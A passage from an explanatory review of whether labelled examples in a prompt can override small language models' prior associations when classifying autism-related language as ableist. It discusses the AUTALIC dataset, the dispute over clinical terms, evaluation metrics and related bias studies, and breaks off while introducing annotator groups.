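# Whether labelled examples in a prompt can override what a language model already associates with clinical terms for autism

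## Labelled examples, prior associations and the dispute over clinical terms

A large language model can pick up a task from labelled examples in its prompt. It is less clear how well this works when the labels contradict what the model learned in training, and the vocabulary used for autism is a hard case. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models still classified calling autism a "deficit" or "illness" as not ableist, even though their prompts included 58 examples of such language that people had labelled anti-autistic.

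A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training uses a very large body of writing to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In that writing, "delightful" tends to appear near praise, and "deficit" in clinical reports and research papers. A prior association is the judgement a model leans towards because of such patterns, before it sees any examples. "Ableist" describes beliefs and practices that devalue disabled people. Bottema-Beutel, Kapp and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Ableist Language*, take this definition from the Center for Disability Rights, an American advocacy organisation, which adds that ableism often rests on the assumption that disabled people need fixing.

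The question matters in practice because companies use language models to screen résumés and moderate posts. A forum for autistic people, for example, may want a moderation tool that applies its members' standard instead of the model's default. Putting examples in the prompt is the way to ask for this that takes the least computing power. The main alternative, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights through further training on examples.

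### In-context learning

In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A short prompt of this kind might read:

```
Review: The plot dragged and I left early.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Funny from the first scene to the last.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
Sentiment:
```

The model continues with the most likely next word, here "positive". The prompt never states the task. The two completed examples show the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout, and they pair particular texts with particular answers. Much research has examined which of these features affect the model's answer.

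Researchers classify prompts by how many labelled examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. The context window, the maximum number of tokens (word pieces) a model can process at once, limits how many examples a prompt can include.

Given a text x and no examples, the model picks the allowed label y with the highest probability P(y | x). With k labelled examples, it picks the y with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x). The model's weights are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two answers comes from the examples.

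### Agreeing, arbitrary and reversed labels

Example labels can agree with a prior association, as they do in the prompt above. They can also be arbitrary, such as "K" for "negative" and "M" for "positive". An experimenter can also reverse the labels (many papers use the term "flipped labels"), so that the dull film gets "positive" and the funny one "negative". What should the model then answer about the film that the last reviewer wants to watch again?

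| Example labels | Answer from the prior association alone | Answer from following the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | positive | positive |
| Arbitrary | no basis for choosing K or M | M |
| Reversed | positive | negative |

When the labels agree with the model's prior associations, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the examples or on those associations. When the labels are arbitrary, reliably correct answers do indicate that the model used the pairings, since nothing in training ties "M" to good reviews. But the model can still sort films into liked and disliked as before and simply rename the two groups. Only reversed labels test override, which means that the model gives the answer the examples call for when its prior association gives the opposite one.

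An experimenter first has to test the model without examples (zero-shot) to establish the prior association, or there may be nothing to override. In a two-label task, a model that answers at random after seeing reversed labels will still give the reversed answer about half the time, so only a rate well above 50% is evidence of override.

The labels in the autism study recorded people's own judgement that "deficit" language is anti-autistic; nobody reversed them. But if a model treats such language as neutral, these labels contradict its associations, as reversed labels would. The autism case is harder to interpret than an experiment on film reviews. When an experimenter reverses every sentiment label, one simple rule (answer with the opposite word) covers all the examples. A collection of sentences about autism labelled by people is more mixed. It may contain slurs that people and models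 both flag, harmless remarks that neither flags, and some sentences on which they disagree. A model can match most of these labels without overriding anything, but to match the rest it has to change how it classifies a particular kind of sentence.

### Random labels, and recognising a task versus learning one

For a while, the evidence suggested that pairing texts with the correct labels hardly affected a model's performance. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used 26 datasets, including hate speech detection, and six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models 16 examples at a time, with either correct or random labels, and used two methods to get answers from each model. Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions,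 and examples with random labels generally still beat no examples at all.

Other features of the examples mattered far more than how texts were paired with labels. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly from the text lost 5 to 16 points. Removing the text-then-label layout lowered scores to about the level reached with no examples, or below it. Using more than 8 examples added little. They concluded that a model may rely on what it absorbed in pretraining, the main phase of training, rather than on the task its examples define. They also inferred that in-context learning may not work on a task whose pairing of texts and labels the model has not already absorbed, a possible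 limit that bears directly on autism.

Random labels are a weak test of override, however. With two possible labels, about half are right by chance, and the set follows no consistent rule, so the model can rely only on its prior association. Min and colleagues also ran a stronger test on nine of the datasets, making every label wrong, which in a two-label task means reversing them. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should have done very badly. MetaICL, a version of the older model GPT-2 with extra training in learning from prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of having examples in classification. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% in classification and still did better than with no examples. These results suggest that the wrong labels influenced GPT-J somewhat and MetaICL very little, and that neither model came close to following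 them.

The results also vary somewhat around the averages. On one dataset of financial sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that Kim and colleagues had since found a substantial drop in classification performance when the labels were the negation of the true ones. The finding that labels barely matter is now best read as a result about the models of 2022, tested with prompts of about 16 examples on standard benchmark tasks. Experiments with reversed labels on larger models have since complicated it.

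Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, made sense of such results by separating two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the general look of the examples and then applying what training already supplied. Task learning means taking a new pairing of texts and labels from the prompt itself. Their formal definition of pure recognition is that the answer depends on which texts and which labels appear, and is indifferent to which label sits beside which text:

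p(y | x_test, {xᵢ, yᵢ}) = p(y | x_test, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Reversing the two labels in the film prompt above leaves both sets on the right-hand side of the equation unchanged, because the prompt still contains the same two reviews and the same two labels. A model that satisfies the equation must therefore give the same answer as before. Pure recognition rules out override by definition, at least when the prompt holds equal numbers of each label.

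To measure the two abilities separately, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and inference or paraphrase (whether one sentence follows from or restates another). With random labels, the models could use only recognition, while with arbitrary labels and no description of the task in the prompt, they could use only learning. The researchers reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt because even the label "0" turned out to have a negative association.

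Scores with random labels stayed flat as models grew and as examples were added. Even the smallest models showed some recognition. With 8 examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Scores with arbitrary labels rose with model size and, in the larger models, with the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary symbols as with correct labels in plain English, while small models barely improved with more examples. Scores with arbitrary labels also rose less steeply on inference than on sentiment, which suggests that models fall back on prior associations when the task is hard.

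This last result is discouraging for anyone hoping to teach a small model a subtle social judgement by example, and the four models in *Beyond Keywords* have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. But parameter counts are only a rough way to compare models from different generations, and Pan and colleagues did not test reversed labels. They also concede that success with arbitrary symbols might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the symbols back to a concept from training. That would do no harm with film reviews, where the concept is the right one, but it could be the whole difficulty with "deficit" language, because the model may map the label "ableist" to something like "contains an insult" rather than the concept the annotators were applying.

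Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both abilities through pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse when competition was stronger. This finding concerns averages over training and does not show which ability prevails when the two conflict on a given sentence.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

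Studies of ableist language mostly report how closely a model's labels match people's, using the same few measures. Suppose people flag 10 of 100 sentences as ableist, and a model flags 30, including 6 of those 10.

- Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right: 6/30 = 0.20.
- Recall is the share of the people's flags that the model finds: 6/10 = 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.30.
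- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two labellers after subtracting what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here the model and the people agree on 72 sentences, 6 flagged and 66 not. Two labellers who flagged at these rates without reading anything would agree on 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.66 of them. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.18.

An F1 of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of sentences people flagged. If people flagged 10 out of 100, a model that flagged all 100 would have a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.18, without being able to tell one sentence from another. A model that flagged none would have a kappa of 0, as would the model that flagged everything, but it would still agree with people on 90 of the 100 sentences, which makes accuracy a poor guide when most sentences are harmless.

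Macro-F1, which Min and colleagues used for classification, averages the F1 scores for each label. In the example, the "not ableist" label has an F1 of about 0.83, which raises macro-F1 to 0.56 and makes the same mediocre performance look much better. Fleiss's kappa extends the correction for chance to three or more labellers, and Rizvi and colleagues use it to compare models with groups of annotators.

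Finding override requires looking separately at the sentences where the model's prior association conflicts with the human label. None of these measures does that. A model can raise its recall on "deficit" sentences by flagging more sentences of every kind, which would lower its precision. It can also follow the examples perfectly on "deficit" sentences and barely change its overall score, if there are few such sentences.

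### The dispute over "deficit", "disorder" and "illness"

All of these measures take people's labels as the standard, but people disagree about clinical words for autism. Their disagreement reflects two views of what autism is. In the medical model, autism is a disorder or deficit in the person, for clinicians to diagnose and treat. Neurodiversity is the view that autism is one valid form of human variation. Its advocates draw on the social model of disability, which attributes much of what disables people to the barriers around them. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues give the example of an autistic job applicant who communicates differently and whose interviewer makes no allowance for it. They insist that neurodiversity does not deny disability, since its advocates regard autism as both a difference and a disability.

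Their 2021 commentary, written for autism researchers by five academics, one of whom is autistic, is the fullest statement of the case against clinical wording. They argue that describing autistic people as lacking something human can influence policy, schooling and public attitudes, and that autistic people may come to apply these descriptions to themselves. They also object to a hidden comparison in the research. Researchers record that autistic people misunderstand non-autistic people and report a deficit, but rarely ask why non-autistic people also misunderstand autistic people (autistic scholars call this mutual misunderstanding the "double empathy problem").

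The commentary also argues that some clinical terms are inaccurate. "High-functioning" usually means "without intellectual disability", but measures of intelligence and of everyday functioning do not correlate in autistic children, so the label misleads readers about how much help someone needs. "Severe" may refer to intellectual disability, limited language or a need for substantial support, and readers cannot tell which. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues want writers to state specifically what they mean. They also suggest "increased likelihood" instead of "at risk", "characteristics" instead of "symptoms" and "co-occurring" instead of "comorbid".

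In their table of alternatives, they object to interpreting every difference between autistic and non-autistic groups as an autistic deficit. They also grant that whether a term is ableist depends on the time, place and manner of its use, so a classifier that flagged every occurrence of "deficit" would not be applying their standard.

In *A Full Semantic Toolbox for Autism Research*, Singer, Lutz and colleagues (2022) defend the clinical vocabulary. They argue that autism covers people whose lives differ so much that scientists and clinicians need every accurate term available, and that "difference" is too vague to describe what some individuals and families experience as a life-limiting disorder. They object that only a subset of the autism community drew up the recommended wording, and that pressure to adopt it has a chilling effect on research and clinical practice. They also complain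 that people often label words ableist without considering the context, a view closer to their opponents' position than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Their worry about who speaks for whom has some support elsewhere. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *A Primer on the Words We use to Describe Autism* notes that some parents do not see their children's experience reflected in neurodiversity, and that autistic self-advocates by definition communicate better than people with significant communication impairments. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues had anticipated this point, answering that some nonspeaking autistic people do take part in the movement and that many caregivers of people with communication impairments support it.

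In *Anti-ableist language is fully compatible with high-quality autism research*, Natri, Abubakare and colleagues (2023) replied to Singer and colleagues, denying that more neutral terminology gets in the way of accurate description. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* goes further, arguing that no term expresses a value-neutral fact, so words like "severe" and "problem behavior" are not plain description, and that research based on unexamined ableist assumptions has no claim to accuracy.

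The premise that no term is neutral is plausible, but it supports less than its proponents want. If it is true, "difference" is not neutral either, and writers have to choose between words by what they convey and whom they hurt. The objection from precision also holds, at least in part. Its strength depends on whether a specific description can replace a summary word without losing anything a clinician needs. The case for replacing "high-functioning" looks strong, but it is less obvious for "disorder", because that word does not stand in for a more exact measurement the writer could have given.

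People who dislike one clinical word do not necessarily dislike the others. *Communication About Autism*, guidance from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, lists "deficit" and "impairment" as ableist terms to avoid but offers "disorder" as a possible substitute.

Surveys of autistic people give critics of "deficit" considerable but qualified support. Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, asked 654 autistic adults which terms they were happy to use. For autism in general, 79.8% accepted "neurological/brain difference", 62.4% "disability", 33.6% "disorder" and 1.7% "disease". (The questionnaire did not offer "illness".) For the challenges that come with autism, about three quarters accepted "differences" or "difficulties", against 23.4% for "impairments" and 11.8% for "deficits". Yet 60.7%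 of the same people accepted "Autism Spectrum Disorder", so "disorder" was more widely accepted in the official name than as a description. This makes it harder to label sentences by the words they contain.

The term "aspie", short for a person with Asperger's syndrome, is a similar complication in the survey. Some members of the group have reclaimed it for themselves, but it can be insulting when outsiders use it. Only 18.0% of respondents were happy to use it. Some associated it with Hans Asperger's links to the Nazi regime, or with people who consider themselves superior to other autistic people, while others kept it because it reflected their original diagnosis.

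Preferences vary by country more on some terms than on others. "Autism Spectrum Condition" was acceptable to 49.1% of British respondents and 20.0% of Australians. On "disorder" and "deficits", Keating and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the six countries with enough respondents to compare. Opinion has split more widely over the older question of "autistic person" or "person with autism". *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a dataset of 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism, cites a survey by Taboas and colleagues in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred the "autistic person" form. Simply Psychology's *Study Finds Divided Views on Autism Language Preferences* reports that Dutch autistic adults were divided on the same question. These two surveys are evidence that autistic people differ in their preferences, but they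 are not direct evidence about "deficit".

Survey results also depend on who responds. Keating and colleagues recruited through a research database, social media and charities, and 555 of their 654 respondents were white. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues accept that written surveys may miss people with marked impairments in writing or intellectual functioning, who are among the people Singer and colleagues have in mind. The figures are strong evidence that autistic adults who complete questionnaires in English mostly reject "deficits", but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

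Autism researchers have tended to hold the older view. *Autism research is in crisis*, a study of how researchers describe autistic people, found that most of those it sampled held a medical-model narrative and that around 60% expressed cues of ableism. If a model's training text includes much of what such researchers publish, "deficit" probably appears there mainly as ordinary reporting language. This is conjecture, since developers do not disclose the training data, but it would explain a prior association between the word and neutral description. The vocabulary is still disputed. Arbey, Demily and Soumier (2026) contend in *Diversity of words and words for diversity* that psychiatric terms carry implicit value judgements which affect how people are treated.

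The labels in the AUTALIC dataset reflect a particular position in this dispute. Before labelling, the annotators attended an orientation on neurodiversity and the history of the medical model, including its link to the Nazi eugenics programme. Their instructions allowed some clinical language, telling them to mark as "not ableist" people's use of medical terms about themselves and general discussion of medical processes unrelated to neurodivergence. Other informed people, given different instructions, would have labelled some language differently.

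Suppose that, in the example of 100 sentences, the 4 flagged sentences the model missed all call autism a deficit, and that a second group of people, who share the outlook of Singer and colleagues, flag only the other 6. The model's answers don't change, but its recall rises from 0.60 to 1.00, its F1 from 0.30 to 0.33 and its kappa from 0.18 to about 0.26.

A test of override therefore always measures whether the model agrees with the people who supplied the labels. If a forum's members find "deficit" degrading and a tool still accepts the word after dozens of examples that label it unacceptable, they have good reason to be dissatisfied, because the tool is not applying the standard they asked for. But counting the tool's disagreements with the annotators cannot show whether it is also wrong about the word.

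## AUTALIC: judgements with no examples and with a few

Nine undergraduates, who volunteered and became co-authors, labelled the sentences in AUTALIC. At least three of them identify as neurodivergent. Rizvi and colleagues divided the 2,400 sentences into three batches of 800 and gave each batch to three annotators, so each sentence has three labels and takes the majority one. They published the final version in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

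AUTALIC takes its sentences from a search of Reddit for 20 terms. Forms of "autism" and "autistic" account for 1,221 sentences, "aspie" for 144 and "autism speaks" for 66. The list includes a few insults but not "deficit", "disorder" or "illness", so sentences that describe autism in those words were collected only by chance. The posts date from 2013 to 2024 and come from 192 forums. r/Aspergers and r/Autism supplied the most, so much of the text is autistic people talking to one another.

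Annotators judged one target sentence at a time, but they also saw the sentences around it. One target sentence could be read as either criticising or endorsing the medical model. The surrounding sentences resolve the ambiguity by showing that the writer believes vaccines cause autism.

### What counts as ableist in AUTALIC

Clinical words are not automatically ableist in AUTALIC. The annotators' instructions also exempt suggestions from neurodivergent people and posts that may come from an autistic person looking for help. Annotators could answer "needs more context", which the researchers later merged with "not ableist".

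The exemptions extend even to terms such as "low-functioning", which Rizvi and colleagues consider ableist. They classified disputed sentences containing these terms as "not ableist" when the writer might be an autistic person asking for advice, reasoning that removing such a post would be unfair censorship. The same words can therefore have opposite labels depending on who wrote them, and both annotators and models have to infer who the writer is from a few sentences.

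The annotators often disagreed despite their shared training (Fleiss's kappa was 0.25), and 48 of 100 highly disputed posts contained medical-model terms or stereotypes. In one difficult sentence, the writer recommends ABA (applied behaviour analysis, a therapy meant to reduce autistic behaviours) for "low-functioning autists". In another, the writer insists that people with autism or ADHD still have to learn basic etiquette. An annotator objected to this second sentence, noting that nobody expects non-autistic people to learn autistic ways of relating.

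The majority flagged 242 sentences, about 10% of the total. Individual annotators used the "ableist" label 1,023 times, but those 242 sentences can account for at most 726 of these uses. So in at least 297 other sentences, only one of the three annotators saw ableism. Given a kappa of 0.25, these counts imply that all three annotators flagged only about 60 sentences. A model that disagrees with the majority label will therefore often agree with one of the trained annotators.

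A related project by the same group, *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), used a stricter rule. Six annotators tried several labelling schemes on posts from Twitter and Reddit. In two of the rounds, the scheme counted any description of autism as an "illness" or "disease" as implicitly anti-autistic, along with sentences focused on curing or diagnosing it. Agreement rose from worse than chance to moderate as the group discussed disputed sentences and changed the labels, although each round used new sentences, which may explain part of the rise. A model that accepts "illness" always breaks this rule, whereas under AUTALIC's rule the correct label depends on who is speaking and why.

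### Four small models and three wordings

Rizvi and colleagues tested Gemma2, Mistral, Llama3 and DeepSeek, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on the AUTALIC sentences. Only DeepSeek was designed to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked the models whether each sentence was ableist "toward people with autism", ableist "toward autistic people", or "anti-autistic", and supplied the neighbouring sentences each time. They then repeated the test with definitions and examples copied word for word from the annotators' orientation.

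The added text is more like a short lecture than a set of labelled cases. It defines neuronormativity, the belief that non-autistic thinking is the norm, and lists harms it attributes to deficit-based approaches. It also comments on a handful of sentences. For example, it describes "This vaccine causes autism" as ableist and "That's so autistic" as dependent on context, and it distinguishes "At least I am not autistic" from "I am not autistic". None of these sentences calls autism a deficit or an illness. The experiment therefore tests whether a general briefing helps small models, but can't show whether labelled examples override a particular association.

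The table gives F1 without the orientation text, then with it. The last column averages the three relative changes.

| Model | "People with autism" | "Autistic people" | "Anti-autistic" | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.19 → 0.24 | 0.33 → 0.34 | +12.7% |
| Mistral | 0.28 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.34 | −0.1% |
| Llama3 | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.11 | +23.0% |
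| DeepSeek | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.55 | −4.6% |

Rizvi and colleagues report that Llama3 improved by 22.96%, the largest gain of the four models, and conclude that it benefited from the examples. That figure is the average of a 55.6% rise, a 40.0% rise and a 26.7% fall across the three wordings. Llama3's initial scores were so low that the 55.6% rise was an increase of only 0.05. Its mean F1 rose from about 0.11 to 0.13, and its best score fell from 0.15 to 0.14. DeepSeek, which scored far higher than the others, did slightly worse with the orientation text under every wording.

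Rewording the question changed scores more than adding the orientation text did. Without that text, switching from "autistic people" to "anti-autistic" raised Gemma2's score from 0.19 to 0.33, whereas adding the text never changed any score by more than 0.05. The text did make Llama3 less sensitive to the wording, which Rizvi and colleagues count as a benefit. They also conclude that anti-autistic ableism is too abstract a concept for these models. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the most conceptual wording, "anti-autistic", gave all four models their best scores when the prompt contained no examples.

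The models' agreement with the annotators was low. DeepSeek had the highest kappa, 0.11, about double the next highest. Gemma2 and Mistral agreed with each other more, at 0.34, so they evidently judge the sentences in a similar way that differs from the annotators'. The annotators' agreement among themselves was only 0.25, which makes DeepSeek's 0.11 less poor than it first appears.

### Which F1?

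Rizvi and colleagues do not state whether their F1 scores are for the flagged class alone or an average over both classes. The same table appears in Rizvi's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, where the caption does not specify this either. Which one they used makes a large difference because 90% of the sentences are unflagged. The next table shows what a classifier would score on AUTALIC if it could not tell one sentence from another. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size.

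| Strategy | F1 on flagged class | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Flag no sentence | 0 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Flip a coin | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

BERT, an older language model that is tiny by current standards, scored 0.43 on AUTALIC before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Before fine-tuning, the layer that turns BERT's output into a label contains random numbers, so the model should score no higher than about 0.18 on the flagged class. The 0.43 is therefore almost certainly an average over both classes, and it is close to the macro-F1 expected from choosing labels by coin flip.

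The same table lists logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that works from word counts, at 0.20. An earlier version of the paper gives its precision as 0.67 and its recall as 0.12, which must be figures for the flagged class. The table therefore seems to mix flagged-class F1 with averaged F1, so it doesn't show that an untrained BERT beats a trained classifier. DeepSeek's scores also look like averages, because an F1 of 0.58 on the flagged class would imply a kappa of at least 0.5 against the same labels, and its kappa is 0.11.

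Llama3's score rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the orientation text, which could mean that it began to flag slightly more sentences or slightly fewer, depending on how the score was calculated. If 0.09 is the score on the flagged class, the model probably found fewer than one in ten of the ableist sentences. If it is macro-F1, it equals the score of a model that flags every sentence, and 0.14 is about what a model would get by flagging 19 sentences in 20 at random.

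Fine-tuned BERT's score of 0.90 is equally hard to interpret. It would be excellent as a macro-F1, surprisingly so given how little trained people agree on the labels, but as a weighted F1 it would be only slightly better than the 0.85 a model would get by flagging nothing. Rizvi and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model still produces many false positives and could cause unfair censorship, which is more consistent with a weighted F1. If they tested BERT on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sentences, none of these baselines would apply. The result suggests that further training on the labels can help much more than a briefing in the prompt, but how much more is unknown.

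### Mistakes about autistic people's own discussions

In the error analysis, 29 of the 42 sentences that Llama3 flagged came from autistic people's own discussions. AUTALIC's exemptions protect these posts, and a moderation tool that removed them would silence the people it was supposed to serve. The small total suggests that Llama3 rarely flagged sentences, unless the 42 were a sample.

Models also flagged as ableist a sentence that criticised Autism Speaks, an American autism charity. The annotators' orientation included the charity as an example of "benevolent ableism", because its awareness campaigns do not focus on autistic people's own views. A reader with that background would see the criticism as an objection to ableism, but a classifier that reacts to negative wording near the word "autism" would label it ableist.

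Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, found similar mistakes in a newer set of models with up to 20 billion parameters. They compared the models' reasoning with that of two autistic annotators on 15 contested AUTALIC sentences. In one sentence, the writer asks whether "autism speak" was good back in the day. The annotators recognised the charity Autism Speaks and took the question as sincere. Most of the models flagged the sentence, and Mistral NeMo interpreted the phrase as the way autistic people talk. The annotators also noticed a slur in a community meme and thought it might be a reclaimed term, but no model flagged it.

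In another of the 15 sentences, someone laughs about their mother's continued denial of their autism. DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion parameters, flagged it on the grounds that the denial reflected deficit framing. The model misread a family anecdote, but it did treat deficit framing as a sign of ableism. The four models that Rizvi and colleagues tested in *Beyond Keywords* tended to do the opposite. Prior associations with this vocabulary evidently differ between models or between prompts.

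Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that results from fifteen sentences and two annotators, who disagreed on three of the sentences, can only suggest hypotheses. They nevertheless conclude that no amount of prompt engineering could correct such errors, because the models lack knowledge that members of the community have. The charity example is a poor basis for that claim, since a line in the prompt explaining what Autism Speaks is might well correct the error.

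### What models associate with autism by default

Researchers can also look for prior associations without using classification. Brandsen and colleagues (2024) found stereotypes about autism in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models represent text. This showed that models had learned such associations, but not whether the associations affected the models' output.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested this with 345,000 answers from six models. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much larger Qwen3 235B, all from 2024 or 2025. The researchers turned 12 documented stereotypes into everyday dilemmas with two options. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, for instance, a user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Each model answered 120 versions of every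 dilemma, with and without a statement that the user was autistic.

They first checked that the dilemmas measured what they were supposed to. Telling a model that the user had the stereotypical trait, or its opposite, changed the advice significantly in 64 of 72 pairings of model and stereotype. Disclosing autism did so in 36. To measure the size of the shift, they used

gap = |P(disclosed) − P(not disclosed)| / max(P(disclosed), P(not disclosed))

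where P is the share of answers that recommend a given option. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% when the user did not, a gap of 0.79. Because the measure is relative, a change from 5% to 10% would also produce a large gap, of 0.50. On invitations, though, the absolute difference is large as well. Across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely.

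Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. Disclosing autism had little effect in the dilemmas about low intelligence, meanness and honesty. The dilemmas in which disclosure changed the advice most were often different from those in which the stereotypical trait did, and the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. This suggests that the models did not simply treat "autistic" as another word for the trait.

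It is less clear whether the cautious advice is a fault. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, and some found the advice affirming while others found it infantilising. One said it "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". The study is good evidence that larger models have strong default associations with autism. But those associations concern what autistic people are like and what they should do, and a model with all of them could still reject "deficit" as a description.

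Smaller studies have found broadly similar results. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT play autistic and non-autistic characters who worked on group tasks and then answered interview questions. They found that ChatGPT treated autistic people as socially dependent. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire for autistic traits, and none scored in the autistic range. They suggest the models may be avoiding a stigmatised answer, but training mostly on text by non-autistic people might produce the same scores without stigma playing a part.

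In *Algorithmic Fragility*, Rizvi and colleagues also asked ten models to rewrite AUTALIC sentences in the voice of an autistic person addressing other autistic people, and again in the voice of a non-autistic person addressing non-autistic people. After excluding three models that could not do the task, they found that the non-autistic versions kept slightly more of the original words, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions preserved the meaning equally well. Mistral NeMo often produced only a heading for the autistic voice, and other models described the task instead of doing it. The researchers blame safety training for these failures, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without it. Some of the extra text may also come from an instruction in their prompt to save the results as a spreadsheet.

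Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) claim in *When Machines Get It Wrong* that leading models accept more myths about autism than people do. They put 28 statements to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and report error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. The comparison is unreliable because their figures for individual statements imply a human error rate of about 24%, and because the study scored people on whether they agreed with a statement but models on a percentage of agreement. They also report that the models were better than people at rejecting the statement that autism is a mental illness. If that result holds up, a model can treat "illness" as factually wrong and still not class the word as ableist.

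### Disabled readers' verdict on GPT-4o

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for a larger model. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a person with a different disability, and kept only stories in which most pilot readers from the relevant group found ableism. Then 110 disabled people marked the ableist phrases in the story about their own group, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. The researchers combined these responses into one human annotation per story, keeping any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. GPT-4o annotated the same stories.

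More than 100 other disabled people then rated the two annotations, believing an AI had written both. They agreed with each 72.3% of the time. Overall, 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's, 23.4% preferred the human one and 32.7% had no preference. Those who preferred GPT-4o's liked its consistency and accessible style, while readers valued the human annotations for their emotional depth and cultural grounding.

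This result does not contradict the poor scores on AUTALIC, because GPT-4o had an easier task. The researchers told it to highlight every explicitly or subtly ableist phrase in stories chosen because they contained such phrases. It never had to recognise that an autistic person's complaint about a bad day was harmless, a judgement the smaller models got wrong. GPT-4o also helped prepare the human responses used in the comparison, by drafting summaries of people's explanations and corrections that the researchers then edited against the originals.

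Early analysis by Smith and colleagues also found lower agreement on the stories about autism, blindness and deafness, especially over which phrases were ableist. In the autism story, the human annotation flagged "a talented software engineer with autism" because many autistic people prefer "autistic person". GPT-4o typically made milder corrections, such as replacing "exceptional focus" with "keen focus". Readers rated GPT-4o's corrections higher for six of the seven stories, but for six of the seven they rated the human annotation slightly higher at identifying ableist phrases, which is what a moderation tool has to do.

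## Fifty-eight flagged examples of "deficit" and "illness" language

*Beyond Keywords*, released in May 2025, includes 58 flagged examples of "deficit" and "illness" language. These come much closer than the general briefing in the AUTALIC experiment to testing whether labelled examples can override a model's existing associations. But Rizvi and colleagues spend only one sentence reporting that the models continued to accept such language, and they don't say how often. Most of the examples may also never have been given to the models.

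### The models and their task

The models were Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. The researchers chose small versions because they had limited computing power. The first three models belong to the same families as those in the AUTALIC experiment. The fourth may not be the DeepSeek model that did best on AUTALIC, because "DeepSeek-LLM" is the name of an ordinary chat model, but the reference that Rizvi and colleagues cite for it describes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

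Each model labelled 2,121 AUTALIC sentences, with the neighbouring sentences for context. The prompt asked for a 1 if the sentence was ableist toward autistic people and a 0 if it was not, plus an explanation of fewer than five words. To this the researchers appended either a persona ("You are an annotator who scored very high on the SATA", for instance) or material meant to serve as examples. The example files held 284 other AUTALIC sentences with people's labels. (The two figures add up to 2,405, five more than AUTALIC contains, so there is a small slip in the counts or a slight overlap.)

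### Three questionnaires and four groups of annotators

The labels in the example files came from AUTALIC's annotators. The researchers wanted to know whose judgements a model reproduces, so they grouped the annotators by their scores on three tests.

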